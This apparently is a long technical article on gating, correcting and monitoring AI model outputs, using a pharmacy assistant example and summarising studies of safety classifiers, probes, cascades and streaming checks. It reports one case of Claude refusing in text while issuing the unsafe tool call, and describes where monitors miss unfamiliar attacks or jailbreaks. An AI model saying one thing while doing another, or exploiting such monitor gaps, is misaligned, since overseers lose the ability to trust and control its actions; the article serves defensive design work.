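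- a check on the tool call itself, which considered the tool, its arguments, the request and the agent's reasoning;
- the same check on the tool call, with feedback that let the agent revise its plan after a block.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe tool executions.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
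| Text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Tool call | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Tool call and plan revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

The tool-call check (p = 0.027) and the version with plan revision (p = 0.007) both gave statistically significant improvements over no check. The text check's improvement narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.060). The difference between checking text and checking tool calls was far from significant (p = 0.744), as was the extra benefit of plan revision (p = 0.614). The experiment therefore supports checking tool calls, but it doesn't show that this works better than checking text.

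The samples also seem smaller than the 1,600 runs per condition that the paper reports, because every percentage for a single model corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 250. The rates therefore probably cover only the scenarios with an unsafe action to avoid. If so, unsafe executions fell from 106 in 1,000 to 81 with the text check, 77 with the tool-call check and 71 with plan revision. Agents attempted only 31 revisions and never switched to a different unsafe call, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

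The results differ greatly between models, which the averages don't show. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the text check did very little and the tool-call check did more. For Claude, the text check cut unsafe executions from 8.0% to 2.4%, while the tool-call check cut them only to 6.8%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency not to call a tool when it refuses in text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 8.0% already excludes calls that Claude never makes. GPT-5.3 improved only slightly under any condition.

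GPT-5.3's results also show that good text is a poor guide to safe actions. In a separate test of written answers, it failed less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%), yet it carried out more than twice as many unsafe tool calls. The researchers suggest that its training for coding agents made it more likely to use tools. In the runs without checks, they found only one outright contradiction between words and actions. Claude refused to loosen the permissions on a protected system file but made a call to change them in the same response.

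Results also varied by type of task. With plan revision, unsafe access to healthcare data fell to zero, but unsafe system administration fell only from 21.5% to 16.5%. Under the text check, unsafe financial transactions rose from 4.5% to 6.5%, but that increase is probably about four cases and could easily be chance.

The checks didn't seem to interfere with legitimate work. According to the paper's text, task completion stayed between 70% and 71% in every condition, though a figure caption lists it as 34% to 38%. The tool-call check by itself only blocked calls. No component in the experiment rewrote a call's arguments, so the results provide little evidence of how well a corrector would do that.

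### What the corrector needs

Ji and colleagues' Aligner receives only the request and the draft. That is too little for the pharmacy, as the table shows.

| Input | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer asked for one box, but the corrector can't tell that 30 is wrong. |
| Conversation history | "And for my daughter?" doesn't name the medicine or her age. |
| Retrieved sources | The corrector has to guess the right dose. |
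| Policy | The corrector doesn't know that the pharmacy allows three boxes per order. |
| Tool calls and results | The corrected text promises an order that failed. |

Some detectors read the request and the draft together for the same reason. In Microsoft's examples, the correction service receives a question, the text and the sources, but no conversation history or policy. A developer using it would first have to rewrite a follow-up such as "And for my daughter?" as a complete question.

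A corrector outside the application also has to find the sources. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting companies' systems, offers a gateway that can call Microsoft's groundedness check. The operator has to specify where the source text is in each request. If the application moves that text to a different field, someone has to update the gateway as well.

### Keeping the output usable

Many systems pass answers between components as JSON, a text format with named fields. A model that rewrites a whole JSON object can lose a bracket or rename a field, and the next program may be unable to read the result. It's safer for ordinary code to extract the text fields, send only those to the corrector and put the results back. Code should then check the whole object against its schema, which lists the fields and the values each one accepts. If the object fails the check, the system should treat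 the repair as failed. Fixed formats can also limit how far an error spreads.

Citations need more care, because a rewrite can leave a citation that looks valid but no longer supports the sentence. Each retrieved passage should have an identifier, such as L2, that stays with the claim. After the rewrite, code can confirm that every identifier in the answer belongs to a retrieved passage, but a model or a person has to check that L2 supports the rewritten dose. Systems that locate citations by character count must also recalculate the positions, since changing "two tablets" to "one tablet" shifts all the text after it.

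Along with the new text, the corrector should return to the rest of the system what it changed, if anything, and whether it found a problem that it couldn't repair. Without that last signal, an unchanged draft could be either sound or one that the corrector failed to repair.

The conversation history should contain the version that the customer saw. If it contains the draft instead, the upstream model's next input will include "two tablets twice a day" as its own earlier statement, and Tsui's experiments suggest that models are poor at detecting errors in their own earlier statements. The customer might also ask about "the one tablet you mentioned", which would not appear in the model's history. The operator should keep the original draft in a separate log that the model never receives, so that reviewers can find overcorrections.

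### A refill order from start to finish

Suppose the customer asks for the dose and another box, and the upstream model returns this object:

```json
{
  "answer": "Take two tablets twice a day with food [L2].",
  "order": {"medicine": "M-104", "boxes": 30}
}
```

L2 is the leaflet passage that allows one tablet twice a day. The model has probably confused 30 tablets (one box) with 30 boxes.

Code separates the answer from the order. The text corrector receives the answer along with the request, the history, L2 and the pharmacy's policy. It changes "two tablets" to "one tablet". Code then confirms that the citation still points to L2, and a second check compares the new sentence with the passage.

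Code holds the order because it exceeds the limit of three boxes. The corrector proposes one box because the request includes the words "another box". Code then verifies that the medicine hasn't changed and that the new quantity is within the limit. The assistant asks the customer to confirm one box before the executor runs.

The draft shouldn't contain a sentence such as "I've ordered your refill", because no order exists yet. Once the executor has placed the order, it returns an order number and a quantity, and code inserts these into a fixed sentence so that the confirmation matches the executor's output. If the order fails, the customer gets a message about the failure.

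The history keeps the corrected answer, the order that actually ran, and its result. If it kept the original call, the model might later tell the customer that 30 boxes were on the way, or repeat the quantity in the next refill. The note in long-term memory should also come from the result, and record one box of M-104 and the date. It shouldn't record a dose, because the assistant can look that up in the current leaflet.

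## Deciding which drafts to correct

A text corrector placed after the pharmacy's generator could receive every draft or only the drafts that the detector flags. With the example's figures, sending it every draft would expose customers to more harmful errors than having no corrector, even though the corrector would then also receive the bad drafts that the detector misses.

### Why correcting everything can do harm

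Of 100,000 drafts, 2,000 contain a harmful error and 98,000 are sound. A corrector that receives them all repairs 80% of the bad ones and leaves 400 uncorrected. It also damages 3% of the sound ones, which creates 2,940 new errors.

If the gate sends only flagged drafts, the corrector receives 1,800 bad drafts and 980 sound ones. It repairs 1,440 of the bad drafts, so 560 bad drafts remain (360 that it failed to repair and 200 that the detector missed). It damages about 29 of the sound drafts.

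| Policy | Original errors left | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct nothing | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Correct every draft | 400 | 2,940 | 3,340 |
| Correct flagged drafts | 560 | 29 | 589 |

In general, let e be the share of drafts that are bad, r the share of bad drafts that the corrector repairs, and d the share of sound drafts that it damages. Correcting everything leaves

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)d

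harmful errors per draft, compared with e if the operator does nothing. It is worse than doing nothing when

d > e r ÷ (1 − e).

For the pharmacy, that limit is 0.02 × 0.80 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.6%. The corrector's damage rate is 3%, nearly twice the limit.

A better repair rate wouldn't solve the problem. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) restates the same condition in terms of the repair rate, which has to exceed the damage rate multiplied by the ratio of sound drafts to bad ones. That ratio is 3 when 75% of drafts are sound and 19 when 95% are. In the pharmacy it is 49, so a damage rate of 3% would require a repair rate above 147%, and even a corrector that repaired every bad draft would damage more drafts than it repaired. A better upstream model raises the ratio, so it can make a useful corrector harmful even though the corrector hasn't changed.

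Reitich measured both rates by having two small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with the other model's worked solution in view. Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right alone. With Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. Mistral got 34.6% right alone. With Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose to 85.2%. Starting accuracy explains only part of the difference, because Llama also spoiled a larger share of its right answers (27% against Mistral's 6%).

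### What the gate changes

Let t be the share of bad drafts that the detector flags and f the share of sound drafts that it flags by mistake. The number of harmful errors per draft is then

e(1 − t r) + (1 − e) f d.

The damage rate now applies to only 1% of the sound drafts. Even if the corrector ruined all of them, it would create 980 errors while repairing 1,440, so the pharmacy would still be better off than with no corrector.

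The gate keeps 200 bad drafts from reaching the corrector, which would have repaired 160 of them. Correcting every draft would leave fewer errors than gating if the corrector damaged less than about 0.16% of sound drafts, or one in 600. Ordinary code that edits a single field might damage that few, but a language model that rewrites free text would probably damage more.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives some idea of real damage rates, though it tested self-revision rather than a separate corrector. In the study, 29 open models revised their own answers without any new information. In the six cases with detailed counts, revision made between 1.4% and 19.1% of correct answers wrong. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-task pairs.

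Zhang also tried a gate that used signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to revise it. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% when it revised everything and 86.0% with the gate. But on a test of causal reasoning, revising everything raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. An operator should compare a gate with both revising everything and revising nothing. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every gate was tested on examples separate from those used to tune it.

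Detecting a bad draft also doesn't show whether the corrector can repair it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models by telling them which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong. Accuracy was 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher than when the models reflected without that help, but how often they found the right answer varied by model. If the pharmacy's retriever found no leaflet, the corrector would have to guess even if a perfect detector flagged the draft. The gate should block that draft or send the system back to retrieval.

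### Setting the threshold

Most detectors return a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the gate acts. Suppose that the score is calibrated, meaning that among drafts with a score of p, a share p really are bad. Correcting one of these drafts removes p × r errors on average and adds (1 − p) × d. Correction is worthwhile when the first number is larger, which happens when

p > d ÷ (r + d).

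In the pharmacy, the threshold is 0.03 ÷ 0.83, or 3.6%. The gate should therefore correct many drafts that are probably sound, because missing a repair does much more harm than risking a rewrite. But correcting every draft does harm overall, because the average draft has only a 2% chance of being bad, which is below the threshold.

The formula treats a new error and an old one as equally bad. Zhang's version has a weight for how bad a new error is relative to an old one, and another for the computation each revision requires. If the pharmacy counted an error its corrector introduced as twice as bad as one it failed to remove, the threshold would rise to 7.0%. The added delay is another reason to raise the threshold.

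The gate needs a second threshold to decide when to block a draft. Suppose the operator considers ten unanswered questions as bad as one harmful error, so each block counts as 0.1 of an error. A corrected draft has a risk of p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d, which exceeds 0.1 once p passes about 41%. The gate would then release drafts with p below 3.6%, correct those between 3.6% and 41%, and block the rest. It would block the drafts that most clearly need correction because one repair in five fails, which leaves their risk too high even after correction. Checking the rewrite before release would lower that risk and let the gate correct more of these drafts.

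Raw scores are often poorly calibrated, so the operator needs pharmacists to label a sample of drafts. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 bad drafts, so it helps to add drafts that score near the likely threshold, then weight the results to match normal traffic. The table shows what the pharmacy might find at three thresholds with the same detector. All the figures are invented, and the middle row uses the same ones as the rest of the example.

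| Threshold | Bad drafts flagged | Sound drafts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Harmful errors left per 100,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 0.2% | 88% | 806 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 65% | 589 |
| Low | 97% | 5% | 28% | 595 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one sends another 4,060 drafts to the corrector. Only 3.4% of them are bad, just under the 3.6% needed to justify correcting them. The total number of errors hardly changes, but the pharmacy pays for more than twice as many rewrites.

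### Why most flags can be false

The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are:

share of flags that are right = e t ÷ (e t + (1 − e) f).

In the pharmacy, 1,800 of 2,780 flags are correct, or 65%. Suppose a better upstream model cuts the error rate to 0.5%. The same detector now raises 450 correct flags and 995 false ones, so only 31% are correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, only 8% are. The detector still wrongly flags 1% of sound drafts, but these now outnumber the bad drafts it catches. With these figures, most flags are false once the error rate drops below about 1.1%.

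In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users of language models. Their best classifier flagged 0.63% of the safe prompts, and 78% of its flags were right. The larger version of Llama Guard 3, a detector from Meta, flagged 9.3% of the safe prompts, and only 14% of its flags were right. For the smaller version, the figures were 16.5% and 8%. Judging each classifier by its own definition of unsafe content was fair, but the researchers had built the classifier that performed best.

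People labeled only the prompts that at least one classifier flagged, so the number of unsafe prompts each classifier missed is unknown. A separate test, made up almost entirely of prompts about crime, suggests that the winning classifier gained precision but missed more unsafe prompts. Changing its threshold raised the share of its flags that were correct on ordinary traffic from 67% to 78%, but lowered the share of prompts it caught in the crime test from 70% to 56%.

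Standard test sets overstate a detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, because they contain far more harmful text than real traffic does. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial detector of social engineering on invented English messages, about half of them harmful, and 95.7% of its flags were right. If only 1% of messages were harmful, that share could be as low as 8.3%. *Baszta* (2026), which describes another Polish classifier, warns that the ranking of detectors on a test set doesn't carry over to real traffic either. A detector that flags a lot can score well where 44% of the text is harmful but have precision below 10% on real traffic.

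A false flag does less harm when the gate sends the draft to a corrector than when it blocks the draft. Blocking the wrongly flagged drafts would deny 980 of the pharmacy's customers a sound answer, while correcting them would still give about 951 of those customers an answer without a harmful error. A gate can therefore be allowed more false flags if it feeds a corrector, though some of those 951 answers may become less useful.

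A detector that marks the suspect phrase, not just the draft, could limit this loss. Software that edits machine translations also tends to change text that was already fine. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025, *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*) reduced these needless edits by giving the software a quality estimate for each word, which improved the results for all three language pairs they tried.

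### Judging the draft with its request

A detector that receives only the draft can't distinguish a good answer from a dangerous one when both have the same wording. For example, "Yes, that's fine" is a good answer to "Can I take this with food?" but a dangerous one to "Can I take four at once?"

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this at Anthropic on classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's older design used one classifier for the request and another for the response. The new one, an exchange classifier, judges the response together with its request. Paid testers trying to get past the classifiers found 13 serious failures of the older design in 695,000 attempts and two of the new one in 226,000, so the rate per attempt fell by about half.

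Two failures are very few, and if the designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. The two designs also guarded different Claude models. So the testers' results are weak evidence on their own, though the reasoning behind the design is sound.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) also supports this, by comparing classifiers' precision when given the request alone and when given both the request and response. Its dataset contains about 42,000 responses from seven open models, of which 3.66% were harmful. Four of the five classifiers had a precision of 46% to 49% with only the request and 58% to 64% with both. The fifth, based on Llama Guard 3, was almost useless without the response but reached 75% with it. All five were trained on both texts, so a classifier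 trained on requests alone might do better with only the request.

Training on the right kind of data mattered even more. Before that training, precision ranged from 6% to 50% when the classifiers received both texts. The pharmacy's detector should likewise be trained on the assistant's own drafts.

### Cascades

A detector that compares each draft with a leaflet may itself be a language model, and running it on everything is expensive. A cascade puts a cheap detector first and sends only the suspicious cases to the better one. If the first stage costs c₁ per draft, the second costs c₂, and a share q of drafts goes on to the second, the average cost is

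c₁ + q c₂.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which had no cascade. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues then tried several designs that used less compute.

The two-stage cascade runs a small exchange classifier on all traffic and sends about 10% to a larger one. The small classifier uses roughly a third as much compute per exchange, so the cascade needs about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 of the compute required to run the larger one on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, so further savings have to come mainly from reducing that stage's compute.

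To decide which drafts to correct, the researchers used a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The model has already computed these numbers to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

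In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system judges those exchanges by combining both scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination works well partly because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
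|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, which is the comparison the paper emphasises, and about 29 times less than the older pair of classifiers, which needed less compute than the exchange classifier. Cascading explains only part of the saving. The two-stage design cut compute 5.4-fold, but a newer, better-optimised second-stage model would have cut it threefold by itself.

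The flag rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a trial on live traffic in December 2025. It includes any queries that should have been refused, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. The second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. The failure rate in the last row is based on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts.

#### What carries over to a corrector

These classifiers block and never rewrite, so the results don't measure the quality of repairs. The 0.05% figure also wouldn't apply to the pharmacy, where 2% of drafts are bad and the errors are ordinary mistakes. The pharmacy can still divide the work between stages in the same way. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one only leads to a second check.

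That stops being true if the second stage is the corrector itself. Suppose the pharmacy's first stage flags 95% of bad drafts (1,900) and 10% of sound ones (9,800). Sending all of these straight to the corrector would leave 480 errors and create 294 new ones, for a total of 774. A second detector that kept 1,800 of the bad drafts and 980 of the sound ones would bring the total back to 589 and avoid almost 9,000 rewrites. The corrector therefore belongs after the last detector in the cascade.

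The second detector can't recover the 100 bad drafts that the first stage releases, so the first threshold should be low.

### Google's probes and a mostly CPU-based pipeline

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade from Google DeepMind that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the requests in between to a language model. Anthropic's system runs a second check on everything that scores high. Google's approach saves more calls, but it lets the probe block a request by itself.

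The language model handled about 8% of cases. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. The work informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The researchers chose thresholds by weighting each kind of error: 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary request, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a legitimate security question that resembles an attack. These weights suit a service where attacks are rare and almost all requests are unrelated to security. A pharmacy would probably give a missed overdose far more weight than an unnecessary rewrite.

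The probes could fail when inputs differed from their training data. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks in very long ones. Newer designs trained on the same short prompts missed only a few percent. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much.

Probes need the model's activations, which a pharmacy that rents its model doesn't have. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade that any operator could run. It first checks a prompt against fixed text patterns, then uses a word-counting classifier on an ordinary processor (CPU), and finally a small neural model on a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs language models. A prompt moves to the next stage when its score is within 0.15 of the decision boundary.

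On prompts from familiar sources, the word-counting classifier settled 80% of cases and only 1.9% reached the GPU. That classifier costs an estimated $2.77 per million requests, compared with $6.80 for the neural model and $13.54 for a larger one.

However, the cascade was less accurate than its middle stage, the word-counting classifier, was alone. The cascade had an F1 score of 0.911, compared with 0.968 for the classifier. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect score is 1. Putting the text patterns in front of the classifier had already lowered the score to 0.909, so the patterns seem to have caused the drop. An extra stage can make a detector worse if it is allowed to make final decisions.

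Unfamiliar attacks caused a more serious problem, because the word-counting classifier confidently passed 72% of them and they never reached the neural model. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the cascade's score from 0.478 to 0.573, still far below the 0.981 the neural model scored alone. But 0.981 overstates how well the neural model performed, because 97% of the test prompts were attacks and flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985. The neural model's precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts.

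| Cascade | First stage | What goes to the next stage | Share reaching the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Probe on activations | High scores | 5.5% |
| Kramár and colleagues | Probe on activations | Scores in the middle | About 8% |
| Majhi and colleagues | Text patterns, then word counts | Scores near the boundary | 1.9% on familiar prompts, 20.3% on unfamiliar ones |

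Google's cascade and the one without a probe both screen requests, not drafts, so neither shows how well a low-compute first stage would find wrong doses. Counting words would probably do badly, since "one tablet" and "two tablets" are both common in good answers. For the pharmacy, code that extracts the dose and compares it with the leaflet would work better. It could release a draft when the numbers clearly match and there is no other medical advice to check, and send everything else to a language model.

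The pharmacy should also send a small random sample of the released drafts to the second stage. Without it, the operator could not notice a decline in the detector's accuracy or errors that the first stage passes with confidence.

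## Keeping the delay acceptable

The pharmacy's gate sends 2.78% of drafts to the corrector, so few customers wait for a rewrite. But the gate can't act until the detector has checked the draft, so every customer has to wait for that check if the system holds back the whole draft until it's done.

### Four ways to measure the wait

Time to first visible text is how long the customer looks at an empty reply. Time to completion is how long the whole answer takes. A safety component can affect one much more than the other. *ADTGuard* (2026) measured both for a safeguard that assesses risk during generation. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, the safeguard increased the time to first token from 104 ms to 127 ms, which nobody would notice, but it increased the time to completion from 19.3 s to 21.7 s.

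An operator can summarise either time as an average or a percentile. If the 99th percentile is three seconds, 99% of requests take three seconds or less.

At the pharmacy's writing speeds, a draft takes 2.0 s and a rewrite takes 1.0 s. Leaving out retrieval, network delays and the detector for now, rewriting adds an average of

0.0278 × 1.0 s ≈ 0.028 s,

or 28 ms. No customer actually waits an extra 28 ms, though. Most wait no longer than before, and 2.78% wait a full second longer. That second doesn't appear at the 95th percentile, but it does at the 99th.

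| Policy | First visible text | Average completion | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the draft as the model writes it | Almost at once | 2.00 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Hold the draft, correct it if flagged | 2.0 s (3.0 s if flagged) | 2.03 s | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Hold and correct every draft | 3.0 s | 3.00 s | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |

With the lower detector threshold from the previous section, the gate would flag 6.84% of drafts. The average added delay would rise to 68 ms, and the 95th-percentile delay would also include the extra second. A better upstream model would barely reduce the 99th-percentile delay, because false alarms alone would still send about 1% of drafts to the corrector.

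The biggest change for most customers is the wait for the first visible word (first column). Holding back the draft lengthens it by about 2 s for everyone, roughly 70 times the average delay from rewriting. If the corrector showed its rewrite as it wrote, the first text of a flagged answer would appear sooner, at about 2.0 s, but nothing could check the rewrite before the customer read it.

### Delays in real systems

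Hu and colleagues measured how long two systems took to rewrite flagged answers. In the one built on Microsoft's content filter, a rewrite took 0.467 s on average and 9.6% of answers needed one, so rewriting added an average of 45 ms per answer. In a public version with a different filter, a rewrite took 1.6 s on average but only 4.07% of answers needed one, so rewriting added an average of 65 ms per answer.

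Some runs took much longer than these averages. In the Microsoft system, the mean of 0.467 s is slightly higher than the 90th percentile of 0.465 s, so a few of the 30 timed runs must have been much slower than the rest. In the public version, the median was 0.469 s but the 90th percentile was 3.9 s.

The choice of components mattered far more. The fast version used probes to pick the rewriter's prompt. When language models picked it instead, the average delay rose to 13.8 s, of which only 0.7 s was rewriting. Keeping the probes but using GPT-5 as the rewriter raised the average to 17.7 s. Neither change noticeably improved the results.

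None of these times includes the filter. A call to Microsoft's filter over the network took between 1.07 and 2.22 s on average, which is longer than the rewrite. Every answer needs one such call, and a rewritten answer needs a second. The pharmacy should therefore time its detector before trying to speed up its corrector. Even a 36 ms detector adds more to the average delay than the corrector's 28 ms, because the detector runs on every draft.

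Rewrites would also be much rarer in ordinary traffic. When Hu and colleagues replayed two days of production traffic (about 150,000 inputs), a filter on responses alone blocked only 0.11% of them. If the system rewrote those responses instead of blocking them, the added delay wouldn't show up even in the 99th-percentile latency.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a detector with a delay target of under 100 ms at the 90th percentile. At 5 to 50 requests a second, its median delay was 19 to 25 ms and its 90th percentile was 57 to 61 ms. The detector outputs a single token, "allow" or "block", so it spends nearly all of its time reading the input. A corrector takes longer because it has to write a whole answer, one token at a time. Its delay target also needs to be set at a higher percentile, because a 90th-percentile target would not cover any of the pharmacy's rewrites.

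### Checking while the model writes

A system can avoid the two-second wait by checking the answer in pieces. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compare three ways to schedule the checks. Let N be the number of tokens in the answer, M the number of chunks, v the writing speed in tokens a second, and D the time for one check. The completion times are as follows:

- Check once after generation: N/v + D
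- Pause after each chunk for a check: N/v + M D
- Check each chunk while the model writes the next: N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D

In the last formula,

Δ = max(0, D − N/(M v)).

A buffer holds each chunk until it passes the check, so the customer sees only checked text. Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next chunk. If checking is faster than writing, Δ is zero and only the final check adds delay.

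The average answer in the study had 160 tokens, the same as the pharmacy's draft. It was split into 16 chunks, and a check took 36 ms. At the pharmacy's 80 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 125 ms to write.

| Schedule | Added to completion | First visible text |
|---|---|---|
| Check once after generation | 36 ms | 2,036 ms |
| Pause after each chunk | 576 ms | 161 ms |
| Check in parallel behind a buffer | 36 ms | 161 ms |

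Parallel checking has the best figure in both columns. It adds 36 ms at every speed Yu and colleagues tested from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 ms to write, so each overlapping check takes 4.75 ms longer than the writing. The formula gives 15 × 4.75 + 36 ≈ 107 ms. Yu and colleagues report 102.5 ms, which matches 14 overlapping checks instead of 15, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

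The calculation is optimistic because it uses the average chunk and the average check. In a real service, customers would sometimes see the text pause. A two-token chunk such as "However," takes 25 ms to write at the pharmacy's speed, which is less time than one check takes. Some checks will also be slow, as the gap between the median and the 90th percentile in *Persona Guardrail* shows.

SentGuard's software splits the text at commas and full stops, including decimal points, so the chunks aren't really sentences. It would cut "Take 2.5 ml" into "Take 2." and "5 ml", and the detector would have to judge the first piece without the second. A pharmacy would need a splitter that keeps a number and its unit together.

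#### More checks, more false alarms

Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two chunks. It also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. Each additional check is another chance of a false alarm. With 16 independent checks at the pharmacy's false-alarm rate of 1%, about 15% of sound answers would trigger at least one. The real figure would probably be lower, because errors on overlapping pieces of the same answer are not independent, but the operator can't assume that the false-alarm rate per answer will stay at 1%.

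A detector trained on whole answers can do much worse on partial ones. On the team's own test set, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe answers at some point, and a version of Qwen3Guard built for complete answers flagged 45%. Training on partial answers raised SentGuard's detection within two chunks from 61% to 89% on a public test set. The pharmacy would therefore have to train its detector on partial drafts and measure its error rates again.

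Early detection can also save time. SentGuard flagged unsafe answers after 5% to 27% of the text, depending on the test set. The system can then stop the upstream model instead of waiting for a draft it won't use.

### Forecasting harm before it appears

Detection can still come too late if the detector waits for clear evidence of harm. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a detector called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. For a request x and a partial answer y, the quantity it learns to predict is

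V(x, y) = E[O(x, y + continuation)].

E means the average over likely continuations, and O is a safety judge's score for the finished answer, from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). For training, four language models each wrote four continuations, and the mean of the 16 scores served as an estimate of this average. StreamGuard learns to predict that mean directly, so it doesn't have to generate continuations when in use.

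Suppose the pharmacy's draft so far is "Take two tablets". It could still agree with the leaflet, because the next words could be "a day, one in the morning and one in the evening". If 12 of the 16 continuations go on to recommend an overdose and score 1, and the other four score 0, the training target is 0.75.

Of 813 unsafe answers, the largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. A comparable detector from the Qwen team, trained to find the point where an answer becomes unsafe, flagged 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. The two had almost the same false-alarm rate (4.5% and 4.6%) on safe answers that resemble unsafe ones. "On time" means by the end of the sentence in which the unsafe content begins, so without a buffer, a customer could already have read most of that sentence.

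A forecast is more useful for blocking than for correcting, because the corrector needs an actual error to repair. When the forecast is high, the pharmacy could stop showing text, let the upstream model finish, and then give the corrector the complete draft.

#### Can the detector keep up?

Kavumba and colleagues compare the time for one check, r, with the upstream model's average time per token, ḡ:

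ρ = r ÷ ḡ.

If ρ is below 1, the detector finishes before the next token appears. Otherwise, when the system shows tokens without waiting, the customer sees about

max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

extra tokens before a block takes effect, where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up. The StreamGuard models took 2.4 to 9.5 ms per check. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 ms per token, so the slowest detector only just kept up, with a ratio of 0.97. With the 70-billion-parameter version, which took 99.2 ms per token, no ratio was above 0.10. The pharmacy's model takes 12.5 ms per token, so the slowest of these detectors would have a ratio of 0.76.

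The formula for extra tokens gives too low a number when the detector is slower than the model and checks every token in turn, because the delay accumulates. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a detector that needs 23.7 ms per step while monitoring 64 answers at once. For the pharmacy, that is a ratio of 1.9, and the formula gives one extra token. But by the time the detector had checked 100 tokens, it would be about 1.1 s behind, and the model would have written about 90 more. With a buffer, the customer would see no unchecked text, but the answer would finish about 1.8 s late. Checking the finished draft once would be much quicker. HaloGuard's developers expect that further optimisation would substantially reduce the time per step when the detector monitors a single answer.

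### Why rewriting is harder to stream

The system can't recall text that a customer has seen. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, describes streaming as a series of irreversible decisions. The system therefore has to add each new chunk to the text so far and check the result before releasing the chunk. If it releases the chunk first, the customer may see a violation even when the check correctly detects it.

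This order adds little delay when the check is ordinary code. Frost's program searches for fixed patterns and saves its progress between chunks instead of rereading the whole text. It took 30 ms in total for an answer of 16,384 characters in 64-character chunks, against 97 ms for rereading everything each time. With 512-character chunks, rereading was faster (12 ms against 29 ms), so saving progress is worthwhile only when the chunks are small.

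Later text can also change the result of a check. In Frost's example, a rule matches the word "color" at the end of one chunk, but the next chunk begins with "s" and the match disappears. The system has to decide based on the text it has, so it will sometimes block a chunk that it would have allowed after seeing the next few letters.

A corrector has a harder job because the sentence it needs to change may already be on the screen. Suppose a draft begins, "You can take this with your other medicine," and two sentences later names that medicine, which the leaflet warns against. The first sentence needs correcting, but the customer has already read it. An app can replace text after showing it, which Hu and colleagues mention as the alternative to buffering, but the customer may have put the phone down by then. A text message or a spoken answer can't be replaced at all.

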